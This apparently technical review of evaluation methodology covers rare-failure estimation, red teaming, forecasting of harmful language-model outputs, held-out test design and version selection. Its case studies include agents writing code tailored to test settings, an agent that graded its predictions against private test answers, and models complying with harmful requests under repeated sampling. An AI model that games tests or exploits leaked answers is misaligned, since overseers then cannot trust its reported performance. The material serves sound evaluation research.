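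The correction requires knowing each group's true share, and the gain in precision depends on whether the company chose the right groups. The program had no failures on 1,000 complete logs, but its failure rate on such logs could still be as high as 0.30%. That would add 0.28 percentage points to the overall rate, more than the entire estimate of 0.2%. Most of a program's failures could therefore be in the group the company considered easy.

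### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* applies the same idea to individual cases. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in ordinary use and Q(x) its probability in a test that makes failures more common. The company draws cases from Q and weights each failure by the ratio of the two:

estimated rate = average of [P(x) / Q(x)] × fail(x)

Here fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average if both probabilities are known and Q can produce every failure that P can. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a small number of trials to learn a Q that favours error-prone inputs. For language models with error rates of about 0.1% to 0.01%, its estimates have a relative standard error of about 1%. Random sampling would need roughly 10 million to 100 million cases to reach that precision.

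In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling on a model's answers instead of its inputs. A language model can refuse a harmful request many times and then comply, because its output is partly random. The researchers gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most probable answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them.

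These rare answers also changed the ranking of two models. Llama complied with fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request got few answers, but with more after 1,000 answers. After 10,000, Qwen had complied with 63.9% of requests. A safety test that takes one answer per request could therefore rate the model that is more likely to comply eventually as safer.

To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues drew them from an altered version of each model that complied more often, then reweighted the results. The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, the method could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 answers sampled directly from the original model would contain no failure about 95% of the time.

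The main weakness is that Q may rarely produce some kinds of failure, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls *under-coverage*. Suppose a program has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of 0.1% in ordinary use, so the true failure rate is 0.2%. Q produces the first kind half the time but the second only once in 100,000 draws. In 99% of tests with 1,000 draws, the second kind won't appear and the estimate will be about 0.1%, half the true rate. In the other 1%, a single failure of the second kind has a weight of 100 and adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is therefore right on average over many tests but wrong in nearly every individual test, usually with no sign of the error.

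### Searching for failures

The company can also look for failures directly, for example by having a second agent modify logs until the program misses a bursting pump. Security and AI researchers call this *red teaming*. It can find failures that random sampling would take millions of cases to reach.

But the number of failures found depends mainly on how hard the second agent looked. Fifty failures in 1,000 attempts do not imply a failure rate of 5%, because the agent kept trying variations of whatever had worked. The only limit that follows is:

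true rate ≥ sum of P(x) over the distinct failures found

For most realistic inputs, nobody knows P(x), the probability that the input occurs, so a search that finds a failure proves only that the failure rate is above zero. Finding nothing doesn't prove that the rate is low, either. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others because it explores the wrong kind of input or gets stuck.

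Some methods search for failures while keeping track of their probability. They need a measure of severity, such as how late the program raises the alarm. The company would take the worst tenth of a random set of logs, use a simulator to generate more logs at least that bad, take the worst tenth of those, and so on. The overall rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

estimated rate = 0.1^(number of steps) × share of the last set that fails

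If 30% of the logs fail after three steps, the estimate is 0.03%. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a version of this method to find prompts that make models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They tested ten open models for both faults, and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for long answers only. They needed as few as 200 evaluations. The probabilities apply to prompts from an artificial distribution they constructed. They present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

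*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does something similar within a single answer, repeatedly shifting the sampling budget toward partly written answers that seem more likely to end in a failure. All such methods depend on warning signs. If the program crashes on a log with an unusual date format but handles nearly identical logs without trouble, increasing severity won't lead the search to the crash.

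### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues forecast failures that never appeared in their tests. They start with a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if a thousand queries produce no bad answer, their elicitation probabilities differ, and the highest ones show how quickly the risk grows with the number of queries.

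They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at the highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed:

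ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The forecast probability is then e^(−e^(−ψ(n))). Under this forecast, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, so the line predicts that one query in 10,000 has a probability above 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has one above 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

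Earlier work on rare failures covered image classifiers and self-driving cars. For language models, Wu and Hilton (2024) used artificial prompts to estimate the chance that a model's most probable output is one particular token. Jones and colleagues then extended forecasting to broader kinds of behaviour.

In their main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below are average differences in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

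| Quantity forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one target answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts based on a bell curve were too low 72% of the time. With 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

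Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword, and the average error was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or similar options in multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions. The error was 1.05 for the share of instructions that led to such a choice, compared with 4.10 for the bell curve.

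The third row of the table matters because many small risks can add up:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one bad answer, although no single query looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and the later sets were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. They didn't test how well the forecasts hold up when users start asking different kinds of questions. They also warn that a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test.

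### Tests of the forecast in 2026

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real users' chatbot prompts that a public collection marks as toxic. The unwanted behaviour was starting an answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tried, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

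Their analysis identifies two assumptions behind the forecast. The scores must continue along a straight line far beyond the test, and the test must include the kinds of query that cause the highest risks later. If a fraction q of queries belongs to a rare, dangerous kind, the chance that it is missing from M test queries but appears among N later ones is:

(1 − q)^M × [1 − (1 − q)^N]

In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. With 96 test layouts and 1,920 later ones, there is about an 82% chance that layouts with many traps appear only among the later ones. A line fitted to the test results then describes only the ordinary layouts, and no fitting method can reveal the others.

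Such gaps may explain why the results differ from those of Jones and colleagues, who generated all the queries about each substance with one language model and one prompt. Those queries were probably more alike than real users' messages. Neither experiment settles how well the method would work for programs that agents build. The pump program gives the same answer every time, so it has no elicitation probability. The company could instead use the program's estimated probability of a fault as the score, but that score would again give no warning of a crash caused by an unusual date format.

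Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. In one early version, though, a model was supposed to keep a password secret, and training improved the forecast but raised the model's highest chance of revealing the password from about 11% to over 50%. Their final method blocks changes that would improve the forecast by raising the risk.

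Other researchers have worked on the scores that go into the forecast. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates to predict average and worst-case harm on new queries, which avoids relying on one exact sentence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly proposes combining its own probability estimates with the forecasts, but its method covers only single-token outputs.

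### When the agent learns about the failures

Finding a failure helps an optimizing agent because it shows what to fix. In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025), a language model wrote programs and received examples of inputs on which they did badly, with explanations of why. It also wrote specialized code for different kinds of input. The resulting programs had about 28 times better worst-case performance than programs from FunSearch, an earlier search method, and their average performance also improved.

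Once the agent has seen examples of a rare failure, they belong to the training split, so success on them no longer shows that the agent has fixed the cause.

The same applies to failures in the held-out set. Suppose the final program misses three bursting pumps in the 2,000 locked logs, which puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.39%. The company shows the three logs to the agent, which revises the program, and the new version gets all 2,000 right. The rule of three would now give a limit of 0.15%, but the agent could have achieved the perfect score with a list of serial numbers like the one in Section 4. The company needs new logs to measure the revised program's failure rate.

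The company can hide some of the failures a search finds from the agent and use them to test the repairs. If the search finds thirty misses due to frozen sensors, the company could show the agent fifteen and test the repaired program on the other fifteen. Success on those would be evidence that the repair works for other frozen sensors of the kinds the search found. The company would still need a random sample, or one with known weights, to estimate how often the program fails in use.

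## How should a held-out comparison be designed and analysed?

The pump company's 2,000 locked logs can support a claim about further logs of the same kind, but not about another manufacturer's pumps (Section 1). The company therefore has to decide what it wants to claim before choosing what to hold out.

### Matching the held-out data to the claim

A claim about a solution may cover new cases of the same kind (for the company, such as more logs from the same pumping stations), new kinds of case (such as logs from another make of pump), or new tasks (such as estimating how long a compressor will last). A claim about new tasks makes sense only for a general solution, such as a harness that can take on other tasks.

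*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) recommends that the broader the claim, the more the held-out set should differ from the training set. It sorted 17 agent benchmarks by the breadth of what they claim to measure:

| What the benchmark claims to measure | What it should hold out | Benchmarks that do |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | New cases of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | New kinds of case | 3 of 6 |
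| Any task in one field | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any field | Whole fields | 0 of 2 |

Only five benchmarks passed, and the count was generous, because it included any whose developers merely planned to add a suitable held-out set.

WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, has no held-out tasks. When the survey appeared, an agent called STeP led its leaderboard with a score of 35.8%. STeP contained routines written for particular WebArena tasks. To find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, it added a fixed ending to the web address. That was reasonable for STeP's developers, who wanted an agent for tasks known in advance. But a company choosing an agent for other websites would learn little from the score.

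### Splitting by source, time and generator

A claim about anything other than more logs of the same kind needs a split that keeps related cases on the same side, which shuffling doesn't ensure. Otherwise the training split can contain information about the held-out cases that a program wouldn't have in real use, a problem called *leakage*.

Cases from the same source often resemble each other. Pumps in one station share a power supply and a maintenance crew, so a program can learn a station's peculiarities from some of its logs and use them on the rest. To test the program on new stations, the company should put all of a station's logs on the same side of the split. *MLE-Bench*, which tests agents on 75 Kaggle data-science competitions, lists an error of this kind among its known problems. In its speech-recognition task, some speakers appear in both the training and test data, so a model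 can benefit from having learned their voices.

Splitting by time means searching on earlier cases and testing on later ones. It also requires removing any data recorded after the outcome. One *MLE-Bench* task is to predict which online requests for a free pizza will succeed. The data includes a field for the giver's username, which reveals the answer. The pump company would have the same problem if its logs included a repair code that engineers added after their inspection.

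When a solution uses a language model, the cutoff date of the model's training data also matters. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a model whose training data ended in March 2025. Where a claim depended on that date, they reported separate results for mathematics competition problems from 2026, which the model can't have seen in training.

A generator is anything that produces artificial cases, such as a simulator, a template or a language model. If the company's simulator marks every bearing fault with the same vibration pattern, a program that detects the pattern will do well on any number of new simulated logs but may still miss real faults. New cases from the same generator show whether the program memorized old ones, but evaluators need a second generator or real data to check whether it learned patterns specific to that generator.

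*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommends training game-playing agents on 500 generated levels of each game and testing them on other levels. Its baseline agents overfitted heavily in most of the games. In some, the gap between training and held-out scores was small only because the agents played badly on both sets, which is a reason to report the held-out score along with the gap.

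### Six rules for a test that an agent might anticipate

After finding that 30% of the successful searches for faster graphics programs failed to transfer (Section 4), Gallego drew up six rules for designing held-out tests:

1. Check the task description for details of the held-out test. Models wrote special code for the settings that his descriptions disclosed by mistake.
2. Vary something that the solution can't list in advance. Models can guess standard values, such as common hash lengths, even if nobody discloses them. They have much more trouble anticipating how the data will be distributed, or whether code that never ran in the search is correct. If the test varies the problem size, it should use an unusual one. Held-out grids of 192 and 1,536 exposed programs that had special code for powers of two.
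3. Don't rely on instructions to prevent tailoring. The sumcheck program in Section 4 obeyed the rule against constants and was tailored anyway.
4. Search the code for branches that test particular settings, but only as a first filter. This is cheap and finds every explicit check. It can't find tailoring that involves no such check, like the multiplication routine in Section 4.
5. Measure performance as well as correctness. Of the nine programs tuned only for the measured settings, eight gave correct results at the held-out setting but ran slower than the starting program.
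6. Report the cause of each failure. A bare failure rate includes harmless cases and leaves out programs that passed with special code for the test.

A branch for a particular setting doesn't prove tailoring. On one hashing task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote separate code for each size in the task description and tuned each version equally, and the improvement carried over to the held-out setting.

Gallego derived all six rules from his own two suites and hasn't tested them elsewhere. The second rule is the central one, but it has a drawback, because cases that are hard to anticipate are usually atypical. If the company tests its program on a sensor that takes a reading every seven seconds, it learns whether the program can handle odd logging rates, but not how often it will be right in ordinary use. The company needs a random sample to estimate average accuracy and a separate set of unusual cases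 to expose tailoring.

### Keeping the agent away from the held-out data

The safest arrangement is to keep the held-out cases on a separate server and show the agent no test scores, as Ursekar and colleagues did (Section 1).

Held-out answers can leak to the agent by accident. In several *MLE-Bench* tasks, the test files that agents receive contain the labels or enough information to work them out. For one task on locating smartphones, the benchmark's notes describe a perfect score as trivial to achieve.

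Returning held-out scores to an agent during its search also weakens the barrier between the agent and the held-out data. Gallego calculates how large the error in a held-out score could be if the agent received only a yes or no after each of ten rounds. With the three settings measured in his tasks, the possible error is larger than the whole range of scores. Limiting it to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings.

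Such feedback led to a dispute on *MLE-Bench* in February 2026, after hundredwz submitted results for an agent called LoongFlow (*Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, 2026). Another user objected that LoongFlow graded its predictions against the private test answers in every round and used the score to guide its search. The user called this equivalent to training on the test set and asked for a separate leaderboard. A third user pointed out that nobody could tell whether entries without public code did the same.

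A maintainer accepted the entry, saying that the benchmark doesn't require teams to publish their code or full methods. The leaderboard then gained a column for known leakage, which marked LoongFlow and the highest-scoring entry, Disarray. By May, the maintainers had moved LoongFlow to a separate table. The submission form completed that month in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) included a declaration that the agent had received no signals from the held-out test set.

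The objection is right about LoongFlow's score. By the definitions in Section 1, the test cases had become part of both the training split and the selection set, so the score no longer measured performance on held-out data. How much this inflated the score is unknown. LoongFlow won a medal in 62.7% of competitions, and the next two entries each won one in 61.3%, so even a small inflation could have changed the order. The leakage column and the declaration both depend on teams to report what they did, whereas keeping the answers on a server would enforce the rule.

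### Analysing the differences case by case

Suppose the company has picked a new program, B, and wants to know whether it is better than its current one, A. It runs both on the same 2,000 logs and makes a *paired comparison*:

1. For each log, subtract A's score from B's. The difference is 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise.
2. Average the differences.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the differences by √n to get the standard error. For right-or-wrong scores, this equals √((d − D²) / n), where d is the share of logs on which the programs disagree and D is the average difference.
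4. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% interval.

If B alone is right on 170 logs and A alone on 130, the average difference is 2 points and the standard error is 0.87 points. The interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points.

McNemar's test (Section 2) compares the 170 with the 130. If the programs were equally good, each of those 300 logs would be as likely to favour A as B:

z = (170 − 130) / √(170 + 130) = 2.3

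A difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time. When there are few disagreements, the exact binomial calculation is better. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of training a model on 60 mathematics problems. The methods led to different results on 21 problems, and 19 of those favoured the same method. The exact test gives p = 0.0002, while an unpaired test gave p = 0.0015.

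A *sign-flip test* serves the same purpose for scores that aren't simply right or wrong. If two solutions are equally good, each case's difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test flips the signs at random thousands of times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) uses this method to compare an agent before and after it edited itself. It ran each held-out task with 48 new random seeds but flipped the signs of all runs of a task together, because runs of the same task aren't independent evidence about other tasks.

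### How many cases?

The sample size for a paired comparison depends on the true difference, Δ, and on the share of disagreements. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the company needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − Δ²) / Δ²

With 15% disagreement, the numbers are:

| B's true lead | Logs needed | Chance of detecting it with 2,000 logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11,800 | 21% |
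| 2 points | 2,900 | 64% |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 93% |
| 5 points | 460 | Over 99% |

The locked set is therefore too small to detect a 2-point lead reliably, even though the result above was significant. If B's true lead is 2 points, the measured lead will fall short of the 1.7 points needed for significance about a third of the time. The company should read a non-significant result as uncertain rather than as evidence that the programs are equal.

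Pairing greatly reduces the number of logs needed. If the company tested each program on its own random set of logs, it would need about 8,100 logs per program to detect a 2-point lead. Rare failures require even larger samples (Section 7).

### Grouped cases

The formulas above assume that the logs are independent. Suppose instead that they come from 400 stations with five pumps each, and that B's advantage varies from station to station. The standard error then grows by a factor of:

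√(1 + (g − 1) × ρ)

Here g is the number of cases per group, and ρ is the correlation between the differences for two cases in the same group. With five pumps per station and ρ = 0.3, the standard error rises from 0.87 to 1.28 points. The 95% interval becomes −0.5 to 4.5, so the 2-point result is no longer significant. Detecting a true lead of that size would take about 6,500 logs.

The company doesn't need to know ρ to allow for this. It can average the differences within each station and treat the 400 averages as its cases. If the stations have different numbers of pumps, it can repeatedly draw whole stations at random with replacement, recalculate the average each time, and use the spread of the results to measure the uncertainty in the average.

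The data should be grouped by the unit the claim is about. If a company has 2,000 logs but they all come from two manufacturers, it has only two cases for a claim about new manufacturers.

### Several comparisons

With five new programs to compare with A, the company has five chances to find a difference that isn't real. The *Bonferroni correction*, also used for failure rates in Section 7, tests each program at the 1% significance level instead of 5%. Detecting a 2-point lead would then take about 4,400 logs.

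This is too strict for some purposes. When Xu and colleagues tested each of 60 problems separately for improvement, they controlled the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those they reported. Both methods reduce false claims of a difference, but the size of the largest difference still tends to be overestimated because of the winner's curse.

The count should include every measure and subgroup the company examined. The simplest way to keep it small is to choose one main measure in advance.

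### Cases, runs and builds

A larger held-out set reduces the chance variation that comes from which examples were sampled, but not the variation between repeated runs of the same solution or between solutions that the same agent builds from scratch.

The company's program gives the same verdicts every time, so a claim about that program has to allow only for the choice of logs. A claim about a harness that calls a language model must also allow for variation between runs. A claim that the agent is good at building programs must allow for both of these and for variation between the programs the agent could have produced, because the company has only one of them.

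If the agent builds b solutions, and the company runs each of them r times on the same n cases, then approximately:

standard error of the agent's average gain = √(S²/b + R²/(b × r) + C²/n)

S is the standard deviation of the true gains among solutions, R is the standard deviation between runs of one solution, and C is the standard deviation of the average gain across cases. Only more builds reduce the first term. Suppose the true gains of the agent's programs have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the company has three of these programs. The standard error is then at least 2.3 points, even with a million logs. Three programs also give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the 95% interval must extend 4.3 standard errors (about 10 points) on either side, instead of the usual 1.96.

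The *MLE-Bench* guidelines call for at least three runs of each agent, which can be too few to rank two agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested whether an improved research agent was better at improving agents than the version that discovered it. With three searches for each, the results varied so much that the paper calls the comparison inconclusive.

Researchers often report only some of this variation. To check the comparison of harness-improvement methods in Section 5, Chen and colleagues ran each method three times in two of the settings. On held-out knowledge work, AHE averaged 47.3 with a standard deviation of 3.1, compared with 50.0 in the main results. They used the same tasks each time, so the standard deviation includes variation between searches and runs but not variation from the choice of held-out tasks.

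Cost is one reason evaluations are not repeated. According to *AI Agents That Matter*, evaluating one coding agent once on a benchmark of 2,000 tasks could cost over $8,000.

### Agents that learn as they work

Variation between builds can be especially large when early results affect what an agent does later. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) studied web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and consult them on later ones. It tested two published methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on three benchmarks, running each experiment three times from an empty memory.

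On 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab, the agent's best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without a memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. Across both memory methods and twelve groups of tasks, memory increased the standard deviation in 17 of 24 comparisons. Standard deviations from three runs are rough, and both methods share the same baseline runs, so this is better evidence of a general tendency than of the size of any one increase.

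The order of the tasks mattered more. WebArena's tasks get harder in the standard order, and the success rate without memory starts near 75% and falls below 40% after about 150 tasks. In this order, ReasoningBank raised the average by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points below the agent without memory. An experiment could have repeated the search many times in the standard order without finding this. To support a claim about how such an agent will perform for real users, an experiment needs several task orders as well as several runs.

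Part of the loss came from bad notes, in which the agents often advised themselves to use programming interfaces even though they could only use a browser. Clearer information about the environment and tasks recovered 31% of the loss in the shuffled experiments, so most of it remains unexplained.

### Measuring the gain when nothing has changed

Comparing the starting version with itself directly measures how much apparent improvement comes from noise. Xu and colleagues call the result a *measured null*. In their study of language models that train on their own answers, they put an untrained copy of the model through the same tests as the trained ones.

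Judged on one answer per problem across 200 problems, the untrained model appeared to learn six and forget nine. The researchers had set it to always give its most probable answer, but the results still changed, mainly because the computer processed many requests together. When they sent requests one at a time, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4.

They also tested a common measure of new ability, which counts a problem as newly solved if the untrained model failed all 128 attempts and the trained model succeeded at least once. By this measure, the untrained model itself appeared to gain 7 of the 25 problems it had previously failed. Requiring two successes reduced that to zero. But when the researchers compared all eleven evaluations of the untrained model with one another, the stricter measure still gave false gains on 5.8% of problems. A null comparison, in which the untrained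 model is compared with itself, can therefore mislead if it is run only once. The researchers found that four evaluations were too few for this measure and nine were enough.

To solve this, they pooled the eleven evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and tested each problem for a significant improvement over it. When they held out each untrained evaluation in turn and tested it the same way, they found no false improvements.

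The results also show why a claim about a method needs several builds. In three training runs each, training on answers from a stronger model improved 36, 37 and 33 of the 60 problems, while training on the model's own majority answers improved 19, 4 and 4. The paired test above (p = 0.0002) compared only the first run of each method, so by itself it is not evidence of how another run would turn out, though the stronger model's advantage did appear in all three.

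A comparison can be unfair even when every solution is tested under the same limits. One of Xu and colleagues' trained models learned its teacher model's long-winded style, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. It therefore appeared to have lost the most ability, although its training method was the most effective of those compared.

Comparison with an unchanged starting version can't show what caused a real gain. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) therefore gives Minecraft agents related experience, unrelated experience, shuffled experience or no experience before a task. If unrelated experience helps as much as related experience, the agent hasn't learned anything specific to the task. With five matched runs per condition, all the 95% intervals included zero, so the experiment couldn't establish a benefit from related experience.

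### Reporting a score after a search

The analysis so far assumes that the company chose B before using the held-out logs. If it still has several candidates, it could use half of the logs to choose one and report that candidate's score on the other half, but the result would depend on how the logs were split.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN that averages over many such splits. It starts once the search has finished and the list of candidates is final:

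1. Take a pool of cases that the search didn't use and split it at random into two halves.
2. Score the candidates on one half and give each a weight that rises with its score.
3. Score the candidates on the other half and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat this for ten splits and average the results.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the cases, allowing for each case's effect on both the weights and the final scores.

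A candidate's weight is e^(s/τ), where s is its score and τ is a constant, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the candidates. The theory holds only if the weights change smoothly with the scores. Picking the single best candidate makes the weights change suddenly, which makes the intervals too narrow when candidates are nearly tied. In a simulation with near-ties, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time with a single winner, compared with 93.7% or more with smooth weights.

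The theory also assumes that there are many cases, drawn independently from the kind the solution will be used on. The candidates must stay fixed, so SIREN describes one completed search and doesn't cover the variation between builds.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on prompts for eleven language models, using questions in mathematics and law. Reporting the highest score on the pool overestimated performance by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. In 167 of 176 comparisons, SIREN also correctly indicated whether the tuned prompts beat the default, against 109 for the highest score.

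These results may overstate how well SIREN performs in practice. The "true" values in this test came from averaging 100,000 splits of the same scores under SIREN's own weighting rule, so SIREN's ten splits were almost certain to come close. The researchers acknowledge that the other methods' errors partly reflect a different choice of target, and they separately compare each method with its own target.

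The weights are also nearly equal. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1 and measure scores from 0 to 1, so a program that scores 76% gets only 6% more weight than one that scores 70%. The result is close to the average of all the candidates. If the company plans to install the best program, it needs that program's score on logs that were not used to choose it.

### What to report

A reader can judge a held-out comparison if the report states:

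- what the claim covers: new cases, new kinds of case, new tasks, or other solutions by the same agent
- how the researchers split the data, and which sources, dates and generators the two sides share
- what the agent could see of each set, how many scores it received, and whether anyone had used the held-out set before
- how many versions the search scored, and how the researchers chose the final one
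- the starting version's score on the same held-out cases
- the average paired difference with its interval, and the number of cases that each solution won
- the number of independent groups, repeated runs and separate builds, and which of these the interval covers
- how many comparisons the researchers made, and how they corrected for them
- how often each solution hit a limit on time, cost or length
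- the causes of any failures on the held-out cases

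## Which version should be kept once the scores are in?

Suppose the pump agent has finished its search and left several versions of its program, each with a score on the 200 logs. The company can run only one program and already has one in use. It can install the highest-scoring version, install a different one, or keep its current program.

Writing a version and deciding whether to keep it are separate steps, so the company can change how it decides without changing the agent. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) calls the parts that handle these steps the proposer and the acceptor, and argues that researchers have put nearly all their effort into the proposer. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) also uses separate data for each step. One agent proposes changes after reading training diagnostics, a second accepts or rejects them by their validation scores, and the test set is used only once, at the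 end.

If the company saves every version, it can make the final choice later, using different data. In the ARC-AGI-3 experiment in Section 6, going back to the version with the best development score would have recovered some of the lost gain.

### What a perfect final choice would be worth

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) measured how much agents lose by submitting the wrong version. The agents entered the 22 competitions in a smaller edition of *MLE-Bench*, with 24 hours and one GPU for each. An agent wrote model-training code, scored it by cross-validation on the training data, revised it, and submitted the version with the highest validation score. The researchers recorded the medal rate, the share of runs whose submission would have won a Kaggle medal.

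They then let some of the decisions depend on the hidden test scores:

| Scores that guide the search | Scores that decide the final choice | Change in medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Validation | (standard practice) |
| Validation | Test | +9 to 11.6 points |
| Test | Test | +9.4 to 16.6 points |

(The paper's conclusion gives the range in the middle row as 9 to 13 points.)

The ranges cover four agents. For the two that explored most broadly, a tree search and an evolutionary search, using test scores only to choose the final version gained as much as using them throughout. Those agents had already written better versions but didn't submit them. For the two greedy agents, the final choice accounted for more than 60% of the possible gain. The rest was probably lost earlier, when misleading validation scores led the search to build on weaker versions.

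Nobody can use this method in practice, because it requires the test answers. The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what a better rule could gain, because a version picked for its test score scores well partly by luck.

Submitting several candidates closes much of the gap. Toledo and colleagues took the versions with the highest validation scores and counted only the one that did best on the test. With three submissions, the agents gained "an additional 10%". That is most of the gap if the figure means percentage points, as it does elsewhere in the paper. This approach works in a contest that counts an entrant's best submission. The company would have to test its three finalists on fresh logs, and the winner's score would again be slightly too high.

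Longer searches made the problem worse. In 90-hour runs, the tree-search agent's medal rate began to fall after about 50 hours. The improved greedy agent's rate peaked at about 53% and then fell too, while validation results kept rising.

### Overfitting or unreliable scores?

Toledo and colleagues describe the gap as systematic overfitting. Several of the same researchers later argued in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, not from memorizing the data.

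In the earlier experiments, agents ran their own validation and reported their own scores, so a version could lead because its validation split was easy or its scoring code was wrong. In one competition, an agent's code compared text labels with numbers, and the scoring function returned an error of zero for any predictions. A search that selects versions by this score will never replace that version, because no other can have a lower error.

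*AIRA2* replaces this with a fixed procedure:

1. Before the search, divide the labelled data at random into 80% for training models, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice.
2. Score every version on the same cases, in a separate environment that the agent doesn't control.
3. Show the agent its score on the search cases, but not their labels.
4. After the search, choose a version by its score on the last 10%, which neither the agent nor the search has used.

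Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their system with and without this procedure on 30 *MLE-Bench* competitions. The table gives the average percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entrants a submission would beat.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the procedure | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

(The paper's text gives somewhat smaller differences, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72.)

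To test for memorization, the researchers also chose the final version by its score on the search cases. If the agents had been fitting those particular cases, versions chosen this way should have done worse on the test as the search went on. Instead, their test scores kept improving and differed only marginally from those of versions chosen on the unused 10%. Choosing by test score would have added only about 4 points.

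This is good evidence that the agents did not tailor their solutions much to the search cases, whose labels they never saw. The timing also favours the newer explanation, because most of the difference had appeared after three hours, too early for preventing a slow decline to be the main cause. Without the procedure, the score fell by only 0.5 points between 24 and 72 hours, with standard errors of about 4 points, so these averages are better evidence of stagnation than of decline.

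But the procedure changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fixed split from that of outside scoring or hidden labels. The fixed split probably helps because any luck in how the data was divided then applies to all versions (Section 2).

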